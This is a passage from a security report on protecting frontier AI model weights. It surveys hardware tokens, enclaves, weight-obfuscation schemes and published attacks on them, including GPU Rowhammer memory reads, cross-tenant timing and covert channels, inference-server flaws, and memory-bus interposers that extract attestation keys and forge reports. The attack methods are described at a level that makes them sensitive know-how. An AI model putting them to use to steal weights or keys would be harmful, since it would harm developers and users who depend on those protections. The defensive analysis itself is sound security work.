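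The person approving a restart usually sees only that a machine has requested a key. An attacker can wait for a planned restart or crash a server to cause one. Requiring a touch on the token is reasonable for a rare action such as releasing a new model, where the person can check the request against a plan. It is a poor control for thousands of routine restarts, because people who approve a request every minute will soon stop checking.

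### Moving the key and the decryption into the accelerator

If the accelerator holds the key and decrypts the weights, the same device guards the key and uses the weights. The Ascend-CC prototype does this by decrypting the weights once into card memory that the host can't read. *Tessera* proposes decrypting them just before use, directly into a small on-chip memory, so that main memory never contains readable weights.

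*Tessera*'s projected decryption speed is 22.1 gigabytes a second, or 98.4% of the peak bandwidth of the memory it was designed for. That would suit an edge device, such as a camera or a medical instrument. An H100 would need decryption about 150 times as fast to keep up with its memory.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes a more ambitious device called a secure weight module, which has not yet been built. It would store the weights and perform all the computation inside one tamper-resistant boundary, with no general-purpose software and only a minimal interface for requests. The accelerator itself would thus become the protected device. To defend against attackers who have already broken into the servers, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) turns to encryption in use, chiefly through existing enclaves on processors and GPUs.

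### Splitting the model between a trusted device and a GPU

The last repair assumes that an attacker can read everything on the GPU. A trusted device disguises the weights before sending them to the GPU, then corrects the results the GPU returns. This works because most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which is linear. For a layer with input X and weights W, the GPU has to produce XW without access to W.

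The obvious way to disguise the weights W is to add a random matrix R of the same size. The GPU receives W + R and returns X(W + R) for an input X, and the trusted device subtracts XR to recover XW. This hides the weights well. But *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that computing XR takes as much work as computing XW, so the device might as well have run the layer itself. Practical schemes therefore use masks that a slow device can remove with little computation.

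The trusted device in these schemes is usually an enclave on the processor, because a USB token would be too slow even for the corrections. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and passes 8,192 numbers from each layer to the next. At two bytes per number, sending them to a YubiHSM 2 and back once per layer would take at least 1.7 seconds per step, before any computation.

### Schemes that protect only prompts

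Several well-known split designs don't try to hide the weights from the GPU. In Slalom, which Tramèr and Boneh published in 2019, the GPU holds the weights W in readable form, and the enclave disguises the input X. The enclave sends X + R to the GPU, receives (X + R)W, and subtracts RW, which it computed earlier. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey, adds that Slalom also checks whether the GPU multiplied correctly.

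*SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) replaces Slalom's mask with carefully limited noise. Its system ran nearly twice as fast as a language model run entirely inside an Intel TDX virtual machine on the CPU. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Talaria, which reduced an attacker's success at reconstructing prompts from over 97.5% to 1.34%. Talaria hides the weights from the customer, but the provider loads them onto an unprotected GPU.

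These systems are useful to customers who don't trust the company running the model, but an intruder on the GPU's host could still copy the weights.

### Masks that are cheap to remove

Zhou and colleagues examined seven schemes that disguise the weights and found that all are built from four simple operations on the weight matrix. Six schemes use one operation each, and ArrowCloak combines several. A column of the matrix is a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction.

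| Disguise | Schemes | What remains visible |
|---|---|---|
| Change a small fraction of the weights | NNSplitter, Magnitude | Nearly all weights, unaltered |
| Add a mask built from a few patterns | LoRO | Everything outside those patterns |
| Shuffle the columns | TransLinkGuard | Every column, in the wrong place |
| Rescale the columns | Soter, TSQP | Every column's direction |
| Mask, rescale and shuffle | ArrowCloak | Structure that the masked columns share |

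Any combination of the four operations reduces to the form (W + S + L)DΠ, where S changes a few entries, L adds the patterned mask, D rescales the columns and Π shuffles them. Adding more rounds therefore doesn't create a new kind of protection. The directions of the columns remain largely recoverable, and Zhou and colleagues' attack, Collapse, uses them to build a working imitation of the model. Collapse succeeded against ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO, all published in 2025.

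ArrowCloak was a response to an earlier attack on column directions. It adds a different multiple of one secret vector to every column, which hides the direction of any column viewed alone. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, showed that reusing the vector leaves a pattern across the whole matrix. They matched 99.92–100% of the disguised columns to the originals without querying the model. Their reconstructed classifiers agreed with the protected ones on 94–99.5% of test inputs.

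ArrowCloak's designers argued that recovering the weights was as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem that underlies much post-quantum cryptography. Liu and colleagues found that the argument was backwards. The designers needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors, but they had instead rewritten their own problem to resemble Learning with Errors.

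Adding secret vectors to the mask helps somewhat. When Liu and colleagues increased the number from 64 to 512 on one language model, the recovered model's agreement with the original fell from 95.5% to 48%. Their attack still matched 99.98% of the columns, and the trusted device had to store and compute more. Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise that mixes columns together. It reduced Collapse's success, on average, to about what an attacker could achieve by querying the model from outside. They tested it on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, did not adapt the attack to it, and do not claim it is secure in general.

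### Models with no public starting point

Both attacks assume that the developer fine-tuned a public model, which the attacker can compare with the disguised weights. If a frontier developer trains its model from scratch, there is no public model to compare, but a thief who already has an earlier version of the model could use that instead.

Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, describe an attack that works without a public model. It targets a design like TransLinkGuard, in which the enclave also adds secret noise to the inputs. Working out the effect of fresh noise would take a full matrix multiplication each time, so the enclave prepares a small set of noise vectors and mixes them at random. All the noise then lies in a small, fixed space, and an observer who identifies that space from repeated use can remove the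 noise. The attack recovered the secrets of one layer of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model in about six minutes. At that speed, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The researchers report that the attack scales to 405-billion-parameter models.

Both weaknesses arise because the trusted device is slow. To reduce its work, designers give it a mask that takes little computation or let it reuse noise, and the attacker exploits the resulting regularity. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) described an earlier attack of this kind on ShadowNet, which drew its masks from a limited set and shuffled the results.

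### Schemes with security proofs

Another approach keeps part of the model off the GPU. *SLIP* (2024) splits each weight matrix mathematically so that a small part contains most of what makes the model useful. The trusted device keeps that part, and the untrusted machine computes with the rest. *SLIP-SEC* (2025) supplies formal definitions and claims the first rigorous security guarantees for such a system with language models. It requires that the exposed part help a thief no more than ordinary queries to the model would.

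Hiding some of a model's weights does not protect them if an attacker can read their inputs and outputs on the GPU. *TEESlice* (2024) explains that an attacker who collects enough of these input-output pairs can solve linear equations for the hidden weights. *SLIP* therefore masks the values it sends to the untrusted machine. Saini and colleagues list *SLIP* among systems that subtract precomputed noise, but they demonstrate their weight-recovery attack on TransLinkGuard. A developer considering *SLIP* should check whether its noise is fresh for every use and who does the work of preparing it.

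*Amulet* (2025) claims to prove that its disguised weights reveal no information about the originals. It needs the enclave only before and after each inference, and inference takes at most 4.8 times as long as on an unprotected GPU. At that limit, the 21-millisecond pass would take about a tenth of a second. *Amulet* is not among the seven schemes that Zhou and colleagues broke down into simple operations, so their result doesn't settle whether *Amulet* is secure.

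*MirageNet* (2026) adds decoys and assumes an attacker who knows the method and has up to 10% of the training data. *SecureInfer* (Nayan and Zhang, 2025) keeps the most sensitive layers inside an Intel SGX enclave and uses the GPU for other multiplications on encrypted values. Moving more work into the enclave reduces the benefit of using the GPU.

This research mainly addresses phones and other devices whose owners might steal the model. Zhou and colleagues exclude GPUs with confidential modes. A laboratory that owns such GPUs has little reason to rely on disguising the weights instead of using those modes, because researchers broke ArrowCloak quickly. *SLIP* and *Amulet* deserve further study, but a proof covers only the attacker and conditions it assumes, and neither scheme has a public record of protecting a frontier model.

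### What tokens do protect

Tokens and HSMs are still useful for protecting stored copies of the weights and controlling who can start a deployment. Thales sells HSMs with multi-factor authentication for cases that need stronger control over operators.

Revoking a host's credential only prevents later loads of the model. If a developer disables the credential at noon, a host that loaded the model that morning can keep running it until someone stops the server and clears its memory. If the host restarts that evening, it can't obtain the data key.

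Tokens are probably most valuable for staff logins. A security key that signs a fresh challenge stops a thief who has only an administrator's password. The common FIDO2 standard also ties the signature to the website's address, so a fake login page can't reuse it. That protects the accounts that can change key policies or approve new software. Malware on the administrator's laptop can still act after a genuine login, so the most sensitive changes need a second person on a separate machine.

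## Whether malware or a neighbouring tenant can still reach the weights

On an ordinary server, malware with administrator rights can read the weights in GPU memory through the driver, and a hardware token does not stop it. Attackers with less access may run an ordinary program on the same machine or be a neighbouring tenant, meaning another customer whose jobs share the server or even the GPU. Since 2025, researchers have found several ways for such attackers to corrupt or spy on other people's work, and one way to read everything on a GPU.

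Most of these results come from GPUs without confidential mode, so they are only indirect evidence about enclaves. Confidential mode doesn't solve the separate problem of flaws in the software inside an enclave.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge in cells arranged in rows. Reading one row repeatedly and rapidly makes charge leak from the rows beside it, which flips some of their bits. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change memory it has no permission to write to. Researchers have known about it in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

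*GPUHammer* (2025) was the first demonstration of Rowhammer on a separate graphics card. The attacker ran an ordinary GPU program on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. It uses GDDR6 memory and has no confidential mode. The attack produced eight bit flips across four memory banks, but none on a laptop RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The flips could make another user's model less accurate, but they didn't reveal its weights.

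NVIDIA recommends turning on the card's error-correcting code (ECC), which repairs single flipped bits. On these cards, ECC takes up about 6% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%. Two cloud providers were renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

### Reading everything on the GPU

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used the same weakness to steal data. A GPU uses page tables to translate a program's addresses into physical locations and to keep programs out of each other's memory. NVIDIA's GPUs store these tables in GPU memory, where Rowhammer can alter them. With a suitable bit flip, an attacker's program can gain control of its own page table and then read or change anything on the GPU. The researchers showed this on an A6000 with ECC off, using a program that had no special privileges and took turns on the GPU with the victim's.

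Researchers copied about 16 gigabytes of weights from language models with seven or eight billion parameters in about a minute and a half. They read all the weights, but used the copies only to identify each model's family and didn't try to rebuild a working model. They also recovered a secret key from a cryptography library in 44 of 1,000 attempts, although the key was in memory for less than a millisecond each time.

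The attack can also spread to the host. NVIDIA's driver doesn't check some of the values written by the GPU before using them, so an attacker who controls the GPU's memory can corrupt the driver and gain administrator access to the host. This works even when the host has an IOMMU, which restricts the host memory a device can reach. In an ordinary deployment, the attacker can then read the memory of every GPU in the server.

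The researchers told NVIDIA in November 2025, and the company replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer. Google paid them a $600 bounty.

### Why ECC is not enough

The ECC on these cards appears to correct one flipped bit in each 16-byte block of memory and detect two, but three can go undetected. Early attacks caused so few flips that two rarely landed in the same block.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) caused far more flips in *GPUThor*. With ECC off, they measured between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, none of which has a confidential mode. The table compares results on the A6000, including those from two related attacks, GeForge and GDDRHammer.

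| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | Most serious result | Works with ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | 16 | Damaged weights | No |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host, if the IOMMU is off | No |
| *GPUBreach* | 45 | All GPU memory and control of the host | No |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host, if the IOMMU is off | No |
| *GPUThor* | 114,488 | All GPU memory and control of the host | Yes |

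With ECC on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one crashed the GPU. The researchers also gained control of the host from an ordinary program. Finding suitable memory locations took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes. One of their methods relied on an error that ECC did not detect. Another used the roughly ten milliseconds between the GPU detecting an error and stopping the program, and worked only with the IOMMU off.

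Lin and colleagues reported *GPUThor* to NVIDIA in April 2026. NVIDIA asked them to keep it confidential until 25 August, when the company planned to publish a security notice.

Frontier models run on HBM cards, which have resisted attack so far. *GPUThor* found no bit flips on the HBM cards it tested, or on newer GDDR6 cards. However, NVIDIA says in its notice that several generations may be affected, including Hopper and Blackwell. Newer HBM also corrects errors inside the memory chip, but researchers have defeated similar protection in computer memory. The number of flips found on the A6000 rose about 7,000-fold in just over a year, so the lack of flips on HBM is weak evidence that it will stay safe.

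### Timing leaks between tenants

Tenants who can't read each other's memory can still slow each other down, and the delays reveal something about what each is doing. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studied NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module. The GH200 counts how often the GPU uses each region of the CPU's memory and moves heavily used pages into GPU memory.

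The researchers divided the GPU using Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which gives each tenant a separate partition. All partitions share the same 256 counters, and tenants in containers also share one driver. A tenant can therefore detect a neighbour's activity from delays in moving its own pages.

The researchers used an ordinary account in one partition to identify which of 20 language models was running in another, with about 94% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72% when they trained their classifier on one cloud provider's machine and tested it on another's. They didn't obtain any weights, but they estimated the number of tokens processed by one small model handling a single request at a time, with an average error of 4.6.

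NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but doesn't consider them a security issue. It said that the leak is coarse and that untrusted tenants don't share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink connection.

A similar leak can occur when each tenant has a whole GPU. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, used two GPUs that reached the host's memory through the same memory controller. An unprivileged tenant timed reads of its own data and detected when the other tenant's GPU was writing. The cause appears to be the IOMMU, which has to look up more addresses when a GPU uses many different pages.

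On servers with Blackwell workstation and server cards, the researchers ranked a neighbouring model's answers by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. They could also often tell when a model had refused a request, if its refusals were shorter than its other answers. About a third of their attempts against newly started models failed. The attack also works only if the model keeps some of its data in host memory and writes to it steadily. A production setup based on the inference server vLLM gave no usable signal because its traffic came in bursts. Placing tenants on separate memory controllers nearly removed the leak.

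### Covert channels

Timing leaks are more useful to an attacker who already has a program on the victim's side. That program can create delays deliberately, and a neighbouring tenant can read them as ones and zeros. Both studies built such covert channels. The table shows how long each would take to send a data key or a terabyte of weights, ignoring transmission errors.

| Covert channel | Bits per second | 32-byte data key | One terabyte of weights |
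|---|---|---|---|
| *PAGE404*, fastest version | 15,500 | Under 0.1 seconds | 16 years |
| Song and colleagues | 20 | 13 seconds | 12,700 years |

These channels are far too slow to steal a frontier model's weights, but easily fast enough to steal the key that decrypts them. They also bypass the victim's network, so neither a cap on outbound data nor a log of connections would catch them. The thief would still need a copy of the encrypted weights. A developer can remove this risk by not sharing its servers with anyone else.

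### What changes in confidential mode

Lin and colleagues list the effect of confidential mode on *GPUBreach* as unknown. The operator usually assigns the whole GPU to one confidential virtual machine, which should help considerably because Rowhammer requires running a program on the GPU, and a neighbouring tenant then can't do so. An attacker who broke into the virtual machine could run such a program, but could already read the weights there.

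Timing leaks may survive confidential mode, because encryption doesn't hide when data moves. Confidential mode doesn't appear in either timing study's description of its machines. Part of the *PAGE404* leak comes from tenants sharing a driver, which they wouldn't do if each had its own confidential virtual machine. The leak between separate GPUs comes from shared host memory. Confidential mode also uses that memory for its bounce buffers, so it probably doesn't remove the cause.

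The unchecked values in NVIDIA's driver may also matter in confidential mode, because Gu and colleagues found that some of the information the driver exchanges with an H100 in that mode has no protection against tampering by the host. If the driver trusted any of this information without checking it, a compromised host might be able to attack the virtual machine from outside. *GPUBreach* didn't test this, but it proposes that the driver check everything it receives from the GPU, which would be sensible with confidential mode on or off.

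None of these studies shows malware stealing weights from a GPU in confidential mode, but none tested for it, so this is not strong evidence that it can't happen.

### Scattering the weights with CloakLM

Large data-centre GPUs appear to hold weights as plaintext even in confidential mode, so an attacker who gets past the access controls can read them. *CloakLM* tries to make the stolen data hard to reassemble. The paper describes the method as an addition to confidential mode, but it also runs on GPUs without that mode.

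*CloakLM* assumes that the serving machine's operating system, hypervisor and drivers are trustworthy. Its attacker is on another host, controls another tenant's GPU on the same network of accelerators, or has attached a device to the PCIe bus. In each case, the attacker sees raw data but has no record of which part of the model is where.

Serving programs store weights in contiguous blocks. *CloakLM* breaks these up by loading the model's layers in a random order and scattering their two-megabyte pages across GPU memory. The GPU still finds the right data through the page tables, so the model works as before. *CloakLM* can also move the pages while the model is running, and it fills spare capacity on the PCIe bus with meaningless traffic to slow down copying.

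*CloakLM* reports tests on NVIDIA L40S cards, which don't support confidential mode. The researchers rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model from an ordinary copy of GPU memory in about eight hours. With *CloakLM*, they couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time. The extra bus traffic increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. In a simulated PCIe attack on a small classifier, the accuracy of the stolen copy fell from about 90% to 50%, no better than guessing.

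Moving the pages took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and doing so once every 1,500 steps caused no visible slowdown. The extra bus traffic slowed loading by a little over a second per billion parameters. If that rate held for a trillion-parameter model, loading would take about 20 minutes longer.

An attacker can defeat *CloakLM* by reading the page tables, which show where every page belongs, or by controlling the serving process, which must read the weights in their proper order. *CloakLM* explicitly excludes from its threat model attackers who can read the page tables, compromise the host or modify the programs that run the model.

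These exclusions cover more attackers than they might seem to. According to *GPUBreach*, the page tables are in GPU memory, so a complete copy of that memory may include the information needed to put the pages back in order. The attacker in *CloakLM*'s test tried different arrangements of the pieces until the model gave a known answer, without using that information.

A thief may also be able to recognise pages by their contents. *GPUBreach* identified model families from simple statistics about each layer, such as the average weight, and fine-tuned models matched their originals almost exactly on these statistics. Someone with an earlier version of the stolen model could try comparing it with the scattered pages. *CloakLM*'s tests don't cover this.

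*CloakLM* is meant to stop a neighbouring host from reading a GPU's memory, but the paper also needs better evidence that this attack is possible. It credits a 2023 study, *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, with copying GPU memory from a host outside the deployment. *GPUBreach* cites the same study for a narrower result, working out how GPUs cache address translations. *CloakLM* also says that attackers may copy the memory by modifying device drivers, which is hard to reconcile with a trusted host.

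*CloakLM*'s overhead is low enough to make it worth adding where someone might obtain a single raw copy of GPU memory, for example by tapping the memory bus. It offers little protection against a compromised host.

### Flaws in inference servers

An attacker who can make the inference server run their code doesn't need Rowhammer or a neighbouring GPU to reach the weights. In August 2025, the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a chain of flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's inference server. An error message revealed the name of an internal memory region, and Triton let outsiders use that region. Anyone who could send requests to the server could take it over without logging in. NVIDIA released a fixed version.

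In November 2025, another security company, Oligo, reported that several inference servers turned data received over a network connection into program objects in a way that let the sender run code. Programmers had copied the faulty code between projects, including vLLM and software from Meta and NVIDIA. In early 2026, vLLM's developers fixed a different flaw that let a request containing a malicious video run code on the server.

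Frontier laboratories may use their own inference servers, which outsiders can't inspect. Those servers may not have these flaws, but they handle the same kinds of input and probably use some of the same open-source libraries.

Running a flawed server in an enclave doesn't protect the weights, because the processor decrypts the enclave's memory for any code running inside, including an intruder's. Attestation still succeeds, since it covers only the software loaded at startup. Restarting the enclave removes the intruder's code but leaves the flaw, so the attacker can return until the developer installs a corrected image and stops approving the old one.

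An intruder who also controls the host can get the weights out more easily, because the host carries all the enclave's traffic. A small program inside the enclave, such as Anthropic's loader, leaves less room for flaws, but even a program without flaws can leak weights through composition attacks.

### Flaws in GPU container software

Containers package a program with the libraries it needs, but all the containers on a machine share its kernel. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives them access to the GPUs. In July 2025, Wiz disclosed a flaw in the toolkit that let a malicious container gain administrator control of the host. NVIDIA rated the flaw's severity at 9.0 out of 10 and released a fix.

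On a shared server without confidential mode, a neighbouring tenant could use this flaw to read other customers' weights. Confidential mode makes the flaw much less serious. The attacker would control the host, but the design allows for a compromised host and gives it only ciphertext. The flaw would still matter if the developer ran the toolkit inside the confidential virtual machine and started a container that someone had tampered with.

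### From one GPU to a complete model

A one-terabyte model spread evenly across eight GPUs puts 125 gigabytes of weights on each. At the speed measured in *GPUBreach*, an attacker could copy one GPU's share, only an eighth of the model, in about 12 minutes. The attack's ability to spread to the host is more dangerous than its access to a single GPU, because an administrator on an ordinary server can read all eight. Confidential mode should prevent that, although the NVLink fabric manager, which sets up the connections between GPUs, is not attested.

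The cards vulnerable to Rowhammer are also unlikely to hold a frontier model. An A6000 has 48 gigabytes of memory, so one terabyte of weights would need at least 21 of them. Large models usually run on dedicated servers, as *CloakLM* points out, so there is no neighbouring tenant to attack them. A company that serves a smaller model on rented workstation cards faces a much greater risk, because a single A6000 may hold the whole model.

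The timing studies don't show how to recover weights from their measurements. The measurements can reveal which model is running, how long its answers are or whether it refused a request, which mainly threatens customers' privacy.

A flaw in the inference server is a more likely route to a complete frontier model. Dedicated hardware doesn't stop an attacker from exploiting it, because the attack can arrive in a customer's request, and neither does confidential mode, because the server needs access to the weights. The thief still has to send out hundreds of gigabytes or more, so a limit on outbound data remains useful after the enclave has failed.

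## Whether enclaves survive an attacker with physical access

Enclaves are designed to keep out malware on the host, but the people who own, repair or deliver a server can also reach its memory modules. In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that use cheap equipment to break processor enclaves through those modules: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three exploit the way server processors encrypt memory.

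TEE.fail matters most for model weights. The researchers extracted a key that vouches for attestations, and attestation decides who receives the data key.

### The same ciphertext at the same address

Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains that current server processors encrypt enclave memory with forms of AES whose output depends on the key K, the physical address a and the data P:

C = E_K(a, P)

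If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times, as long as the key hasn't changed. This is called deterministic encryption.

Suppose a program stores a yes-or-no answer at one address, and an attacker watching the memory connection sees the ciphertexts A, B, A, A. The attacker knows that the first, third and fourth answers match. If they learn what A stands for, they can read the answer every time A appears. Intel describes WireTap as building a dictionary that translates ciphertext into plaintext. The method works on data with few possible values.

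A 256-bit key has far too many possible values for such a dictionary. But signing software often processes a secret number a few bits at a time, using each group to pick an entry from a short table. An observer who recognises the chosen entries learns the secret number piece by piece. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) recovered an Intel attestation key this way from a single signing operation. Constant-time code, which hides secrets from anyone timing it, doesn't prevent this.

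Weights are probably a poor target for the same method, and an attacker would do better to go after the keys. At two bytes per weight, each 16-byte AES block holds eight weights, and whole blocks will rarely repeat at one address.

Adding a version number that changes with every write would hide the repeats. Intel's older SGX enclaves for PCs did this and also detected altered or replayed memory. But they supported at most 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, and Intel dropped these protections when it raised the limit to a terabyte for servers.

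### Missing replay protection

In a replay attack, an attacker records the ciphertext at a memory address and writes it back later. The processor decrypts it correctly and gets an old value, such as a setting that the program has since changed. An authentication tag alone doesn't prevent this, because the old data comes with its old, valid tag, so the processor also needs a way to check that the data is the latest version.

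TDX and SEV-SNP are designed to stop a hypervisor from tampering with memory through software. Intel says its server encryption gives "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against someone with physical access to the memory modules. Operators therefore shouldn't rely on the replay detection that *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes once an attacker can open the server.

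The processor also sends memory addresses unencrypted. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues used these addresses to reconstruct which parts of memory an enclave was reading (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*).

### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

Each attack uses an interposer, a small device between a memory module and the motherboard.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
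|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed in 2025 | 30 September | 30 September | 28 October |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Enclaves attacked | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Equipment cost | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Method | Observes memory traffic | Redirects memory addresses | Observes memory traffic |
| What it obtained | SGX attestation key | Read and write access to SGX memory | Intel provisioning key, and a program's signing keys on AMD |
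| What an attacker could forge | SGX reports | SGX reports, if used to take attestation keys | SGX and TDX reports |

WireTap's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that their attack mainly breaches confidentiality, while Battering RAM mainly breaches integrity. They also tried WireTap on blockchain networks that admit any machine with a valid attestation. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an undated post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, the researchers joined Secret Network's test network with a forged attestation report and received its secret seed.

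Battering RAM uses an interposer to make two addresses lead to the same place in memory. The interposer behaves normally while the server starts and is switched to its malicious mode afterwards (The Hacker News, 2025). It can therefore pass the processor's check for duplicate addresses, which runs only at start-up.

TEE.fail extended WireTap's approach to newer servers. Chuang and colleagues took the provisioning certification key, which vouches for the keys that sign SGX and TDX reports, from a machine that Intel rated fully up to date. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, excluding the server, compared with about $170,000 in earlier estimates. That is within RAND's budget for an amateur attacker. The attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel, which a server's owner already has (*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, 2025). The attack takes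 three minutes according to the article quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), or about 15 according to the Ritual engineer.

Chuang and colleagues had a narrower result on AMD, whose latest processors hide a virtual machine's ciphertext from the hypervisor but not from a device on the memory connection. They extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptography library, running inside a confidential virtual machine, but did not extract the processor's own attestation key. Sakurai notes that SGX and TDX keep their attestation keys in main memory, where they are easier to reach.

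### From the processor's key to a borrowed GPU report

TEE.fail doesn't break into the GPU, whose own signing key is out of the interposer's reach.

A verifier checks one report from the processor and another from the GPU, but according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, NVIDIA's report isn't tied to the virtual machine that the GPU serves. An attacker can therefore pair a forged processor report with a genuine report from a GPU in another computer. A nonce proves that the GPU's report is recent, but it doesn't prevent this attack because the attacker can forward the nonce to the other computer.

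Chuang and colleagues tested this on dstack, software for running applications in TDX virtual machines. They ran two programs without enclave protection, a programming notebook and a front end for a language model, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation.

### What a key service would release

The key service described earlier relies on a signed report that covers the software's measurement, a nonce and the enclave's temporary public key. Someone with an extracted provisioning key can produce a valid signature over any values, so they could forge a report that contains the approved software's measurement and a public key whose private half is in ordinary, readable memory. The service would encrypt the data key with that public key and send it, and the log would record an approved release.

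The thief would still need the encrypted weights and, if the service requires one, a valid credential. An intruder on a compromised host may be able to get both. Attestation is supposed to make a stolen credential useless by itself, but a thief with a suitable server of their own could also supply the attestation report. Guards at the developer's data centre wouldn't prevent this, because the thief wouldn't need physical access to the developer's machines.

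The published demonstrations described here did not extract any model's weights. The closest parallel is the attack on Secret Network, where all the validating machines share one master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one machine's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without forging a report. A developer that releases the same data key to hundreds of hosts has a similar weakness. A technician with access to one host might extract the enclave's temporary private key and decrypt the service's reply.

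### Whether physical attacks are in scope

Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM fell outside the protection its memory encryption offers, a limit it had stated in 2021. It did not plan to assign them a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position on the newer attack of that name. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no mitigations, because SEV-SNP doesn't cover physical attacks.

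*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, argues that the attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave physical attacks out of the threat model. In June 2025, before the attacks appeared, *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) had already said that, in practice, users of confidential virtual machines have to trust the server's location.

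The chip makers disclosed the limit in advance, but the attackers they exclude are among those a frontier developer worries about most. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, names data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as realistic sources of access. Someone could also tamper with a server before delivery. In NVIDIA's design for customers' data centres, the suspected thief is the data centre's owner.

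KU Leuven says the attack leaves no trace. The Ritual engineer calls physical attacks "loud", because somebody has to get the equipment past guards, install it on a working server and retrieve the data. Both may be right, since the server may keep no record even though several people know what happened. The need to involve those people gives some protection against a criminal gang, but much less against a state that can order its own citizens to cooperate and keep quiet.

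People inside a cloud company may also be able to read encrypted memory without going near the server. The engineer describes configuration tables that the host passes to a virtual machine, which contain code that the machine's kernel runs. If attestation doesn't cover the tables, an insider could use them to read the memory. Edgeless Systems, a security company, reproduced such an attack on a server with SEV-SNP.

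Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, sets a lower standard. She is quoted in the post as saying that confidential computing is for making compelled disclosure "technically too expensive", and that removing the host from the trusted base is a bad goal. Her standard is reasonable for customer data, since a cloud company that helped steal it could lose its business. It is less reassuring for weights, because a single theft is permanent and may be worth billions to the thief.

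### Binding the GPU to the processor

The most direct fix for a borrowed GPU report is to have the GPU sign an identifier for the virtual machine it serves, such as a hash of that machine's public key. The key service would then reject a GPU report paired with a processor report from a different machine.

This forces the attacker to connect a real GPU, but the attacker can still forge the processor's report. The attacker could attach a GPU in confidential mode to an unprotected virtual machine, and the GPU would correctly identify that machine. In the usual design, the weights are readable in the virtual machine before they reach the GPU, so the attacker could copy them there.

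Binding would help more if the key service released the data key directly to the accelerator, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic have proposed. A forged processor report would no longer give an attacker the key, and a report from a borrowed GPU would yield only a data key that the borrowed GPU alone could decrypt. The accelerator would then have to restrict what the host can run on it.

### Tying keys to known machines

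An attestation report identifies the processor model and its software but doesn't show where the processor is. Flashbots, a blockchain research company, points out that a server in a basement can produce the same valid report as one in a guarded data centre. The key service can close this gap by checking the processor against a list of known ones.

Each processor has a unique identifier, and the manufacturer's certificates tie its attestation key to that identifier. An attacker who extracts the key from a server at home can forge any measurement but can't change which processor the key belongs to. The service rejects the attestation if that processor isn't on the developer's list.

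A developer that owns its servers can keep the list itself, but one that rents servers needs their owner to vouch for each machine. Several schemes now exist for this.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Processors | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE) | The owner | Intel | No equivalent for other makers |
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | AMD | Meant for cloud providers |
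| Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) | The cloud provider, through a TPM security chip or a virtual one | Confidential virtual machines | Adds the TPM's weaknesses and 300–550 milliseconds |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations | Those with a readable identifier | People have to inspect each machine |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and Arm | Relies on that organisation's physical security |

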